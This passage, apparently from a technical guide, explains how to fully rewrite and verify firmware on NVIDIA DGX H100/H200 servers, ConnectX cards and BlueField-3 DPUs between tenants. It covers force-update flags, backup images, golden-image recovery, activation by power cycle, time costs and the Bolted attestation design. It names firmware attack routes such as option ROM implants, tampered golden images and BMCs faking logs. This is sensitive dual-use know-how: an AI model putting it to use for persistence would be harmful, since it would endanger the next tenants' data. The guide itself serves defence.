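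According to the manual page for *flint*, NVIDIA's low-level flash tool, a normal update writes a single image, and successive updates alternate between the two locations. The previous image therefore probably stays in the other location, though a second forced update after a restart should overwrite it. The tool also has a `-dual_image` option that writes both copies, but it's unclear whether the DGX's adapters accept it, because they restrict direct access to the flash.

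### NVIDIA's sample update of a DGX

NVIDIA publishes the full output of `mlxfwmanager` updating a DGX H100/H200. The tool finds nine ConnectX-7 devices and updates eight. The output lists each of the eight as part of a four-chip card, so the server's eight cluster adapters are on two boards. Each chip needs its own firmware write, and replacing one board replaces four firmware stores.

All eight adapters show the same versions before the update:

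| Code | Installed version | Available version |
|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | 28.42.1000 | 28.43.2026 |
| PXE option ROM | 3.7.0500 | N/A |
| UEFI option ROM | 14.35.0015 | N/A |

The tool can't open the ninth device, the internal bridge, so the output shows neither a part number nor a firmware version for it. An operator therefore can't record what firmware the bridge is running, and should ask NVIDIA for the procedure or list the bridge as unverified.

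Because of the bridge, the run ends with a general error message even though all eight updates succeeded. It is better for a script to check that eight writes completed, since stopping at any error would reject a healthy DGX and ignoring errors could miss a real failure.

The sample doesn't include a storage adapter (NVIDIA part number MCX755206AS-NEA). That card uses a separate firmware file, and if the file is missing from the folder, the tool has no firmware to write to it.

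NVIDIA allows about 30 minutes for the ConnectX-7 updates. Its procedure schedules them after the step that cuts mains power to activate the motherboard and GPU tray firmware, so the adapters need another restart to run their new firmware.

### Whether an update replaces the option ROMs

The package almost certainly contains option ROMs, despite the "N/A" next to them. The name of NVIDIA's file for firmware 28.43.2026 includes "UEFI-14.36.21" and "FlexBoot-3.7.500". The update log also shows the tool writing a single "boot image" to each adapter. According to NVIDIA's manual for its firmware tools, nobody can add or remove an option ROM separately on cards with secure firmware, which accept only officially signed images, because that would modify the boot image.

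The tool most likely shows "N/A" because it can't read the ROM versions inside the protected images for these cards. In the same manual, another ConnectX-7 with secure boot enabled also shows "N/A" for the available ROMs, but one that is only "capable" of secure boot shows their version numbers.

An operator can test this after the restart by checking the ROM versions. In NVIDIA's example, the UEFI ROM should change from 14.35.15 to 14.36.21. If the version is still 14.35.15, the update did not replace that ROM. The PXE ROM's version can't be used for this test because it is 3.7.500 both before and after the update.

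On cards without secure firmware, an administrator can install an option ROM with `flint brom` or remove it with `flint drom` without touching the main firmware. NVIDIA's flash tool also has options to keep the ROM already on the card or use the one in the new image. The option to keep the existing ROM works only with the image formats of newer cards, which suggests that newer cards take the new ROM by default and that the oldest ones, such as the ConnectX-3, keep the existing one. An operator cleaning a ConnectX-3 should therefore choose the new ROM explicitly.

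The status line in NVIDIA's *mlxfwmanager* can also mislead. In one example, the tool reports a ConnectX-5 as "Up to date" although the card has none of its available option ROMs installed. The status evidently depends only on the main firmware, so an altered option ROM could go unnoticed. NVIDIA tells users to add the force option when only the PXE ROM needs an update.

### Option ROMs and Secure Boot

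An implant in an option ROM can spread to other firmware. In December 2014, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated an attack called Thunderstrike, in which the option ROM of a plug-in device replaced a MacBook's boot firmware. Reinstalling the operating system would not have removed the new firmware.

According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*, from firmware 28.47.1026 onward the server has to trust Microsoft's 2023 certificate for Secure Boot to let the card's option ROM load. NVIDIA's current example for the DGX H100/H200 uses version 28.48.1132, so the requirement applies there too.

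Without the certificate, the UEFI should refuse to run the ROM, and the server could no longer boot over the network through that card. The key exchange key that NVIDIA added in UEFI version 1.8.0 isn't enough, because the certificate has to be in the allowed list. An operator should check that it's there before updating the cards, and again after any reset of the Secure Boot keys. Turning off Secure Boot would restore network booting, but it would also remove the check on every other option ROM in the server.

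A server that never boots over the network doesn't need these ROMs. NVIDIA lets an administrator turn them off in the card's stored configuration. The code stays in the flash, but the server should no longer run it.

The operator should make this change on every card. NVIDIA notes that on some servers, the UEFI ROM on one card also controls other cards of the same type that have no UEFI ROM. One remaining ROM could then handle network booting for several cards.

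### Settings and addresses that survive

NVIDIA's *mlxconfig* describes the tool that changes a card's stored configuration without rewriting its firmware. The settings survive a reset and include whether a port uses InfiniBand or Ethernet and how many virtual network devices the card offers. NVIDIA does not state that they also survive a firmware update, but they almost certainly do, since otherwise every update would undo an administrator's choices.

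`mlxconfig` also works on cards with secure firmware, so a customer who has full control of the host but can't install altered code can still change settings that the next customer inherits. To clear them, the operator runs the tool's `reset` command and reboots. The `-e` option then shows the default, current and next-boot values side by side.

A ConnectX chip can appear to the server as several PCI functions, which the operating system treats as separate devices. According to NVIDIA's *mlxconfig Commands*, a backup covers only one function's settings, so the operator has to repeat it for each. Repeating the reset for each function is also sensible. As with a BMC backup, a saved configuration should date from before any untrusted user had the server.

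A normal update also keeps the card's network addresses. If a previous user changed them, the card could appear on the network as a different machine and get access meant for that machine. The factory addresses remain in a protected part of the flash, and on some cards a `flint` query shows them beside the current ones when the two differ.

One stored setting can block cleaning. A feature called Secure Host lets an administrator lock a card with a 64-bit key, after which software on the host can't update the card's firmware or change its configuration. A provider could set a key before handing over a server to prevent much of the tampering described above, but a customer could also set one and leave without revealing it. NVIDIA's only recovery method for a lost key requires physical access. A technician fits a jumper that makes the card ignore its flash, reboots the server, rewrites the firmware,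 removes the jumper and reboots again.

### How a card checks new firmware

A ConnectX card with secure firmware checks four things before it accepts an image:

- The image has a valid signature.
- It is for the same model of card.
- It also enforces signatures.
- Its version is not on a list of forbidden versions.

The firmware already on the card performs these checks, so an implant there could skip them, as it could on a BMC. The card's own secure boot, which is separate from UEFI Secure Boot, gives stronger protection because it should check the firmware each time the card starts. NVIDIA's sample output lists secure boot as enabled on the DGX's cluster adapters.

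An operator can check the firmware type with `flint query`. The attribute `secure-fw` means the card accepts only officially signed images from the host. `signed-fw` is weaker, because there may still be ways to load an unsigned image. `dev` means the firmware is signed with a test key, and `debug` means it is a debugging version. Neither belongs on a production server, so either is a reason to investigate.

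### Intel cards and optical transceivers

The DGX H100/H200's Intel network cards need a separate update because `mlxfwmanager` handles only NVIDIA devices. NVIDIA refers operators to other instructions for the Intel E810-C. Intel's usual tool for its cards is the NVM (non-volatile memory) Update Utility. Intel's BootUtil can also write or disable the option ROM on many of its cards. The operator should check that the chosen package includes the option ROM, and shouldn't assume that it resets stored settings.

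Optical transceivers, the modules that connect a card to a fiber cable, can also have their own firmware. NVIDIA's `flint` can update some of them through the network card, in about two minutes each. However, NVIDIA's transceivers reject an image with the same version number as the one they already run, which NVIDIA says saves time in large clusters. Replacing a suspect transceiver is simpler than rewriting its firmware, which would require installing a different version and then reinstalling the original, if the module allows it.

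### The BlueField DPU

A BlueField DPU is a small server on a card. In DPU mode, the default, its Arm processors run Linux and control traffic between the host and the network. Malicious software on the card could therefore read or change unencrypted traffic and interfere with a host that boots over the network.

The table shows what each procedure writes on a BlueField-3. "NIC firmware" is the code for the card's network controller. "Arm boot firmware" is the card's ATF (Arm Trusted Firmware) and the UEFI that runs after it.

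| Store on the card | Host reimage | Full BFB bundle | Recovery from golden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC firmware | Unchanged | Rewritten, if the option is on | Rewritten |
| Arm boot firmware | Unchanged | Rewritten | Rewritten |
| Operating system on eMMC | Unchanged | Rewritten | Rewritten from the network |
| NVMe drive, if fitted | Unchanged | Only if it is the installation target (inferred) | Only if it is the installation target (inferred) |
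| Card's BMC firmware | Unchanged | Depends on the bundle and instructions | Not by the golden images |
| Card's ERoT firmware | Unchanged | Unclear, but has its own package | Not by the golden images |
| Golden images in the card's BMC | Unchanged | Unchanged (inferred) | Read but not rewritten |
| Stored NIC configuration | Unchanged | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |

Reimaging the host does not overwrite any of these stores, because the installer writes to the host's drives. An installer that also updates network firmware, as the DGX OS installer does for ConnectX cards, might update the DPU's NIC firmware, but it would not change the DPU's operating system or BMC.

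### What a BFB bundle writes

NVIDIA distributes BlueField software as BFB files, and its *Deploying Software Using BFB* describes two main types. The full bundle contains firmware, the Arm operating system and DOCA, NVIDIA's software for programming the card. The firmware bundle leaves out the operating system, so installing it can't remove malware from the card's operating system.

The operator normally sends the file to the card's BMC, which passes it through RShim, a channel for loading start-up code onto the card. The card then restarts into an installer, which writes to the eMMC. Cards with an NVMe drive can also hold an operating system there, and the operator should erase whichever of the two the installer doesn't use.

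NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode* is inconsistent about the NIC firmware. It first says that the bundle contains the firmware but does not install it automatically, then says that the bundle updates it by default. The safe choice is to set `WITH_NIC_FW_UPDATE=yes` in the configuration file that accompanies the bundle and check the firmware version afterward.

The instructions also differ on the card's BMC. One procedure implies that a regular bundle updates it. The other first updates the BMC (about 12 minutes) and the ERoT (about 20 seconds) from their own packages. The second procedure is better for cleaning, because the BMC is then running new firmware before it delivers the bundle.

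NVIDIA also offers a "deferred" update, still in beta, that prepares new firmware in the background while the card keeps working. It is a poor way to clean a suspect card because it uses only the firmware bundle and leaves the existing operating system in place. In DPU mode, the administrator also has to save the card's BMC login in a file on that operating system, where malware could read it and then attack the BMC.

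#### Finishing the installation

The task's progress reaches 100% when the file transfer ends, but the installation may continue long after that. To know when it has finished, the operator has to read the RShim log and wait for a message such as "DPU is ready".

Restarting the host may not activate the update either. NVIDIA warns that in DPU mode the update will not apply unless the operator shuts down the Arm operating system first. New firmware for the card's BMC and ERoT needs a power cycle of the whole server to take effect.

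The last step is to disable the host's access to RShim, as NVIDIA tells users to do after installation. NVIDIA ships BlueField cards on the assumption that the host is trustworthy. If a provider skips this step, a customer with full control of the host could install different software on the DPU, and that software would still be there for the next customer.

### Recovery from golden images

A BlueField-3 in DPU mode can also restore itself from images that its BMC stores. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes two of these, called golden images, one for the NIC firmware and one for the Arm boot firmware. NVIDIA or the server's manufacturer typically installs them at the factory. They let the card boot far enough to fetch an operating system over the network, but they don't include one.

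An administrator starts the recovery with a command on the card's BMC. The main steps are:

1. The BMC checks that the card's PCIe slot is in reset, so that the host can't use the card, and stops if it isn't.
2. It reads both golden images from its own flash.
3. It restarts the card and writes the Arm boot firmware, then the NIC firmware.
4. It sets the card to start from the network.
5. The card downloads a BFB file from a server that the operator has prepared, and installs the operating system and newer NIC firmware.
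6. The BMC restores the normal boot setting and resets the card, which activates the NIC firmware.

By default, the BMC allows 15 minutes for the golden images and 60 minutes for the network stage. An administrator can set it to stop before the final reset, but then the new NIC firmware does not run until someone power-cycles the card.

This is the most thorough automatic procedure for the card, since it replaces the NIC firmware, the Arm boot firmware and the operating system without relying on any of them. But it relies completely on the BMC, the golden images and the network server. If an attacker has changed a golden image, the recovery installs firmware the attacker chose. A compromised BMC could also print the full log of a successful recovery without writing anything to the card.

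A provider that "reprovisions" every DPU between customers may therefore never have rewritten the images that the DPUs recover from.

#### What protects the golden images

The main protection for a golden image is the login to the card's BMC. Anyone with administrator access to the BMC can replace the image, either by copying a file to it or by sending a Redfish command. NVIDIA describes no signature check at this step. Its Redfish example also fetches the file over unencrypted HTTP, so someone on that network could alter the image in transit.

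If its secure boot is on, the card should still check signatures when it starts the restored firmware, but a genuine older version could pass.

The version number is especially weak evidence here, because the BMC takes the NIC image's version from the file name. A file with the wrong contents and the right name would show the expected version. It could also survive a later update, since the BMC skips a golden image whose version matches, unless the operator uses the force option.

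The SHA-256 hash of each golden image is better evidence. The BMC can report it, and the operator can compare it with the hash of a file downloaded from NVIDIA. This works only for images installed after the BMC was upgraded to version 24.07-14 or later, so an older factory image may have no hash to compare. There is also a verification command, but NVIDIA doesn't explain what it compares the image with. All these results come from the card's BMC, so they are more trustworthy after the operator has rewritten the BMC's firmware.

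As a further safeguard, NVIDIA lets the server disconnect the card's BMC and Arm system from the management network. Only the platform's root of trust can send the command, and the connection then stays off through restarts. The connection is on by default, so a provider has to set this up.

### An order for cleaning a BlueField-3

The dependencies above suggest this order:

1. Disable the host's access to RShim and put the card's management connection on an isolated network.
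2. Update the card's BMC and ERoT from their own packages, and power-cycle the server. Reset the BMC's settings and change its password.
3. Force-write both golden images from files downloaded from NVIDIA, and compare their hashes.
4. Install a full BFB bundle with the NIC firmware option on, and set a new password for the Arm operating system. Erase any other drive on the card.
5. Reset the stored NIC configuration.
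6. Shut down the Arm operating system, power-cycle the server and check every version.
7. Confirm that the host's access to RShim is still off.

If the operator has specific evidence that the card's BMC is compromised, this order isn't enough, because the old BMC firmware handles its own replacement in the second step. A DPU is a plug-in part, so replacing it is usually easier than using an external programmer. A card from another server needs the same cleaning before use.

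## Running the full rewrite and checking that it happened

A full firmware rewrite of a DGX H100/H200 takes a little over two hours. Each stage can report success and still leave old code in place, usually because the version number already matched, the backup image kept its old contents, or the restart did not load the new code. An operator can avoid these problems by choosing the right options and doing the steps in the right order, but it is harder to prove afterward that the rewrite happened.

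### The order of the steps

NVIDIA designed its November 2026 procedure for routine updates. With the force option on, much the same steps should rewrite every component for which the packages contain an image:

1. Stop all jobs and monitoring, then compare the installed versions with those in the packages. A heavy load can disrupt an update and leave a component unusable. The comparison can't reveal an implant, but it shows which components an ordinary update would skip. It also identifies servers that are too old to update in one step. Those with either of two 2023 releases, for example, need an intermediate version before release 24.09.1.
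2. Turn on the BMC's ForceUpdate flag and check its status.
3. Update the BMC on its own and restart it with `ipmitool mc reset cold`. The BMC delivers most of the other firmware, so it should be running its new code first.
4. Check the flag again, in case the BMC restart cleared it, then update the motherboard tray. The server has to be on. An update file that contains only empty braces selects every component in the package.
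5. Update the GPU tray, wait for its background copy to finish and power-cycle the system. The power cycle starts the new firmware in the UEFI, PCIe switches, retimers and most of the GPU tray.
6. Let the server finish booting and compare the versions again. The ERoTs and CPLDs may still report their old versions, because they have not lost mains power yet.
7. Request a background copy for the BMC and then for the UEFI. Waiting until after a successful restart keeps the old backup available in case the new image doesn't start.
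8. Turn the server off through the BMC and unplug all the power supplies for five to six minutes. The wait lets stored charge drain, so that chips on standby power actually stop. Cutting mains power starts the new firmware in every updated component, according to NVIDIA.
9. Update the network cards from a clean operating system. This update runs on the host, so it is safer once the BMC and UEFI are running new code.
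10. Update the TPM and the drives. They come last because the BMC and UEFI can deliver these updates only if both are recent enough.
11. Turn off the ForceUpdate flag, check its status and compare the versions one last time.

This order can require a second power cut for the network cards. The update tool prompts the operator to reboot after a ConnectX-7 update, but according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a reboot does not properly load firmware 28.36.1010 or later, and the server has to lose mains power again. In NVIDIA's 2024 guide, the operator avoided this by updating the cards before unplugging the server. Operators can still use that older order, which saves about six minutes.

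Under DGX OS 6 with a kernel older than 5.15.0-1112-nvidia, Intel's update tool can't open the E810-C card, so the old firmware stays. Updating the kernel first fixes this, and DGX OS 7 doesn't have the problem.

Scripts also need to allow for slow restarts. NVIDIA describes a 2024 BMC version in which restarting the BMC could also restart the HMC, so it is worth waiting for the HMC to respond before updating the GPU tray. After a mains power cut, the BMC is usually available within three minutes but can take ten.

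These steps replace code but leave most settings unchanged. The operator can reset the BMC to factory defaults after the BMC restart and clear the UEFI's variable store after the system power cycle. Erasing the drives and reinstalling the operating system should come last, once everything involved is running new firmware. Until then, the operator can run the host-based updates from a temporary Linux system that doesn't use the server's drives.

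### Skipped components and the force option

A success message is weak evidence that the tool wrote any firmware. In NVIDIA's sample update of a Vera Rubin switch tray, the last status report lists only the BMC's ERoT, as updated, and the BMC itself, as "In progress". The tool then reports success for all components. It may well have updated them all, but the output doesn't show it.

The most common reason a store goes unwritten is probably a matching version number. According to NVIDIA's 2024 guide, the BMC skips a component if the installed version matches the one in the package, unless the operator forces the update. The guide also says that `nvfwupd` exits with an error code after any update failure. A skipped component presumably doesn't count as a failure, so a script that checks only the exit code would miss it.

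Skipping a rewrite of identical firmware saves time during ordinary maintenance. A bug report in Red Hat's tracker describes reapplying the same UEFI image as unnecessary and suggests skipping it. But an operator who doubts the installed code needs to reapply the image.

NVIDIA's products handle this differently:

| Target | If the version is identical | How to force the update | Older versions |
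|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100/H200 | The BMC skips the component | A flag in the BMC, which stays on until someone turns it off | Allowed with the flag on |
| BlueField-3's own BMC | The update fails with an error | An option in each update request | Not stated |
| Vera Rubin BMC and compute trays | Not stated | An option in the update file | Allowed with the option |
| Vera Rubin switch tray | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed by default |

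Whether a BlueField rewrites a BMC that already has the right version depends on which interface the script uses. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* describes an older interface that always forces the update and a newer one that forces it only if the request includes `"ForceUpdate":true`. NVIDIA recommends moving to the newer interface because it plans to stop supporting the old one. If an operator moves a cleaning script without adding the option, the script will stop rewriting BMCs that already have the right version. The update fails with a visible message, "Component image is identical", but a script might treat that message as success.

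For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA presents the force option as a way to install older firmware and doesn't mention using it to reinstall the same version. In its examples, a forced update of the BMC tray takes 10 minutes 38 seconds, and an ordinary update with the same package takes 10 minutes 41 seconds. The similar times suggest that the forced update writes the full package, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

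Forcing an update also lets the BMC install a genuine old version with a known flaw. The operator should check the package's hash and version first, and turn the force-update flag off afterward. Turning it off mainly prevents accidents, because NVIDIA's procedure for turning it on requires only a BMC login, so an attacker with an administrator's password could presumably turn it back on.

Retimers are an exception on the DGX H100/H200. Since release 26.07.2, an operator can write the retimer firmware from the current bundle but can't return to the firmware in an earlier bundle, even though the version number is the same in both. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. As a result, an operator can't get around a skipped retimer update by installing an older bundle and then the current one.

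### Backup images

On the DGX H100/H200, the operator starts each background copy with a Redfish command called `CommitImage`, naming `HostBMC_0` or `HostBIOS_0` as the target. The BMC's reply shows only that the task has started, but it includes a task number that the operator uses to follow the copy until it reaches 100%.

A BlueField-3 writes each BMC or ERoT update to the inactive image and makes the background copy automatically after a successful boot. NVIDIA notes that the card rejects further updates until the copy finishes, so a script that sends several updates has to wait for the status "Completed" between them.

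NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* describes a `background_copy` command in `nvfwupd` for the GB200 and GB300. An empty target list selects every component that supports copying. Newer versions of the tool can also wait for the result, checking both images every 20 seconds for up to ten minutes and reporting success when their version numbers match. In the document's example, copying a BMC image took about seven and a half minutes.

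Matching version numbers are poor evidence that a forced rewrite replaced the backup image. Suppose the active and backup images are both version 5, and the operator rewrites the active one with a clean copy of version 5. If the background copy to the backup image never starts, the numbers still match and the tool reports success, but the old backup remains, along with any implant in it.

The copy may also not run when the versions match, as on the DGX B200. The operator can instead force a second update of the BMC and UEFI, as NVIDIA's 2024 guide describes. The operator should restart both components between the two updates, because if each update goes to the inactive image, as on the BlueField-3, a second update without a restart would probably overwrite the same image.

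### Activation

New firmware can be in the flash but not yet running. In an example from NVIDIA's *Updating the BMC*, the tool prints "Firmware update successful!" before the operator restarts the BMC. Until the restart, the old code keeps running and could interfere with later steps.

Removing mains power at the end is the simplest way to avoid a restart too weak to load the new firmware. The last version check should come after the power cut, because an earlier check can show an old version on a chip that the operator has already rewritten, or miss a chip that never loaded its new code.

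Someone has to unplug six power supplies on each server, or 6,000 for a thousand servers, unless the data center has remotely controlled power strips. For newer servers, NVIDIA's *About the nvfwupd Tool* lists an activation command that cuts auxiliary power, the standby supply that keeps the BMC running. NVIDIA uses this command in its Vera Rubin instructions. The command returns immediately, but the BMC can take up to five minutes to come back, so the operator has to check the versions later to see whether the new firmware loaded.

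If the BlueField-3's ERoT has firmware 00.02.0180 or later, it can restart itself and the card's BMC without a power cycle of the whole server. The restart command fails with a no-pending-firmware error if no new ERoT firmware is waiting, so a script can use that error to detect an update that left nothing to activate.

### Time and cost

The following figures use the times NVIDIA published with its July 2026 release, its estimate for the network cards, and the upper end of its range for the power drain.

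| Stage | Motherboard parts in sequence | Motherboard parts in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard tray, including the BMC | 85 minutes | 69 minutes |
| GPU tray | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Mains power off | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total | 132 minutes (2.2 hours) | 116 minutes (1.9 hours) |
| Idle GPU time for 1,000 servers | About 17,600 GPU-hours | About 15,400 GPU-hours |

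The last row multiplies the time by eight GPUs and 1,000 servers. It excludes reboots, drive and TPM updates, background copies and failed attempts, so the actual total will be higher.

Updating in parallel saves only 16 minutes because a few parts account for most of the time. The BMC takes about 25 minutes, the two CPLDs 32 and the UEFI 8. These add up to nearly the whole parallel time, so the updates probably still run one after another. Older estimates can be misleading, since NVIDIA's 2024 guide gave a parallel time of 33 minutes for the motherboard tray.

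A forced run may write the BMC twice, once on its own and again in the one-shot motherboard update. The second write adds about 25 minutes, or 3,300 GPU-hours across 1,000 servers. It may replace the backup image, so it isn't necessarily wasted. An operator who doesn't need the second write can update the other motherboard parts individually.

Rewriting the CPLDs and power supplies takes more than half of the sequential motherboard time. Neither is an obvious place to steal data from, and skipping both would save about 46 minutes per server, or 6,100 GPU-hours for the same fleet. A provider could reasonably rewrite them less often than the BMC, UEFI, GPU tray and network cards. The GPU tray takes only 11 minutes, so there is little reason to skip it.

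The commercial impact of the full rewrite depends on how often a server changes users. Each rewrite takes 2.2 hours, which is 9% of the server's time if the user changes every day, 1.3% if the user changes every week, and 0.3% if the user changes every 30 days.

These figures assume the operator can update many servers at once. According to the 2024 guide, `nvfwupd` accepts a list of servers but updates them one after another. Updating just the two trays on 1,000 servers this way would take about 55 days, even with parallel updates within each server. A large operator would need to run many copies of the tool or use cluster software such as Base Command Manager.

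### What a version string proves

A version string proves only that a component, or the BMC on its behalf, reported that version. A compromised BMC can fake its own update, and it also relays the version numbers of most other parts in the server.

Even uncompromised firmware can give a wrong reading. When someone removes a fan module from a DGX H100/H200, the BMC shows 1,848 RPM for the missing fan because it misinterprets the voltage in the empty slot. NVIDIA tells operators to check by looking inside the chassis. When the result matters, firmware also needs a check that doesn't rely on its own reports.

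Version numbers are still worth collecting, because a wrong one shows that something failed. The update log and the time the update took add a little more evidence that the rewrite happened. But malicious BMC firmware could fake a normal log and wait the right amount of time, so none of this rules out an implant in the BMC.

### Signed measurements

A signed measurement, like the signed hashes from the ERoTs in GB200 switch trays, is much stronger evidence than a version string. The request should include a new random number for the chip to sign with the measurement, so that nobody can reuse an old report from when the server was clean.

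Unlike the ERoT's signature check at start-up, a measurement identifies the exact image, so the operator can reject even a genuine older version.

A measurement covers only what the chip reads, and a standard reference value can't cover settings. If the component's own firmware does the measuring, an implant in that firmware may be able to report the hash of a clean image, so a separate chip such as an ERoT is better placed to measure it.

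NVIDIA's update procedure for the DGX H100/H200 relies on version numbers to confirm an update. H100 GPUs can sign measurements of their firmware as part of confidential computing, which may help check the VBIOS. An operator should ask NVIDIA whether the DGX's ERoTs can report measurements for the BMC, UEFI and the other components they protect, and for the backup images.

### Reading the chip and replacing the part

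*Reading a flash chip* with an external programmer shows its entire contents, including settings and free space. The operator can compare the code with the vendor's image and examine the rest separately. Like an external rewrite, this takes enough work that it suits a machine under suspicion better than a routine change of user. An external programmer can't read most memory inside a chip, such as a CPLD's configuration or an ERoT's own firmware.

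Rewriting the chip destroys any evidence of an attack, so reading it beforehand can show whether the server had an implant. A second read afterward can show whether the rewrite worked.

Reading every flash chip in a large fleet is impractical. Spot checks can find a widespread problem, but they can easily miss a rare implant, and they can't establish that a particular server is clean. If 10 of 1,000 servers had an implant, reading the right chip on 50 randomly chosen servers would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would require reading the chip on about 260 servers.

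*Replacing the part* is the only option that removes all the old contents, including anything in memory that nobody can read. It works best for drives, power supplies and network cards. Replacing a motherboard or GPU tray costs far more.

### Bolted, a tested design for checking servers between customers

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes and tests Bolted, a system that checks a server's firmware by measuring it before each new customer uses the server. Trammell Hudson, who had earlier demonstrated the Thunderstrike attack, co-wrote the paper.

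A server goes through these steps:

1. The customer's script moves the server to an isolated network called an airlock, where it can't infect other servers.
2. The server runs LinuxBoot, a small Linux-based replacement for much of the UEFI. It can start from flash, or the existing UEFI can download it.
3. Each program in the start-up sequence measures the next one and records the hash in the server's TPM.
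4. The TPM signs the results, and a separate verification server compares them with a list of accepted values.
5. If the values match, the server joins the customer's network and receives the customer's operating system and encryption keys. Otherwise it goes to a pool of rejected servers.

The customer can run the verification server and decide whether the firmware is acceptable, rather than leaving that decision to the provider. Compiling the same LinuxBoot source code always produces the same image, so a customer can inspect the code, compile it and check that the server is running that exact version. Where the provider can't replace the original UEFI, the customer has to rely on a reference measurement from the provider.

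#### Measured costs

Preparing a server with LinuxBoot in its flash took less than three minutes without the check and less than four with it. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues estimate that the check added about 25% to the time. LinuxBoot made up for some of the delay by starting in 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for the standard UEFI.

The tests also covered a stricter setup with encrypted storage and network traffic. With the standard UEFI, Bolted took about seven minutes to prepare a server. Foreman, a common provisioning tool that performed no security checks, took 1.6 times as long, mainly because it copied a full system to the local drive and then restarted the server. Bolted used network storage and read only the parts of the system it needed.

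Once the server was in use, encryption slowed a large sorting job by about 30%. Its overhead on four scientific benchmarks ranged from about 18% to 200%, depending on how much the servers communicated. A customer who trusts the provider's network can use the firmware check without encryption and avoid the slowdown.

In small tests, preparation times stayed fairly steady with up to eight servers starting at once but rose substantially at 16, partly because the prototype could check only one server at a time. The 16-server cluster lacked hardware TPMs, so the researchers simulated them using delays measured on another server.

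#### What Bolted would add on a GPU server

If a similar check added one minute to each of 1,000 eight-GPU servers, it would use about 130 GPU-hours, compared with 17,600 for a full rewrite. The check can find altered firmware but can't repair it, so someone still has to rewrite or replace the firmware in a rejected server.

Bolted is also limited to measuring code that the main processors run. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address the BMC, Intel's Management Engine, or the firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives. In 2019 they knew of no standard, working method for a device such as a GPU or network card to prove to an outside party which firmware it is running. On a DGX H100/H200, the original design would therefore cover the UEFI and leave most of the other 90 or so firmware stores unchecked.

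Bolted relies on LinuxBoot to clear a server's memory before another customer can use the server. That protection assumes the provider can't rewrite the firmware remotely through the BMC. On a DGX, the BMC is the normal route for rewriting the UEFI, so a provider adapting this design would also need to verify the BMC.

### When each choice is justified

The right procedure depends mainly on how much control the previous user had and what the server will do next.

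| Situation | Rewrite | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same trusted team starts another job | Routine updates on the normal schedule | Version numbers |
| A customer with full control of the host leaves | Forced rewrite of the BMC, UEFI, GPU tray, network cards and drives | Signed measurements where available, plus version numbers and logs |
| A second-hand server arrives, or a server will hold especially valuable model weights | Full forced rewrite, including backup images and settings | Signed measurements, plus external reads of the BMC and UEFI flash |
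| There is a specific sign of an implant | External rewrite or replacement of the suspect parts, then a full forced rewrite | External reads before and after, where possible |

The main argument for forcing a rewrite between ordinary customers is that it doesn't depend on finding an implant first. Its main weakness is that the old firmware helps install the new firmware. Measurements from a separate chip make up for much of that weakness at little cost, so a provider choosing new servers should ask for them. Without them, a forced rewrite is still far better than a routine update, but the provider can't honestly call the result verified.

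Routine updates and a periodic forced rewrite may be enough for a rented server that has only run customers' programs in well-isolated virtual machines, because those customers should not have had direct access to the firmware. If a customer escaped from a virtual machine or obtained a BMC password, the server needs the same treatment as one that a customer fully controlled.

External reads and new parts are worth the expense when there is a specific sign of an implant. The operator should disconnect the server from the management network, copy the contents of the suspect chips before rewriting anything, and keep any parts removed. This evidence may show how the attacker got in and which other servers need the same treatment.
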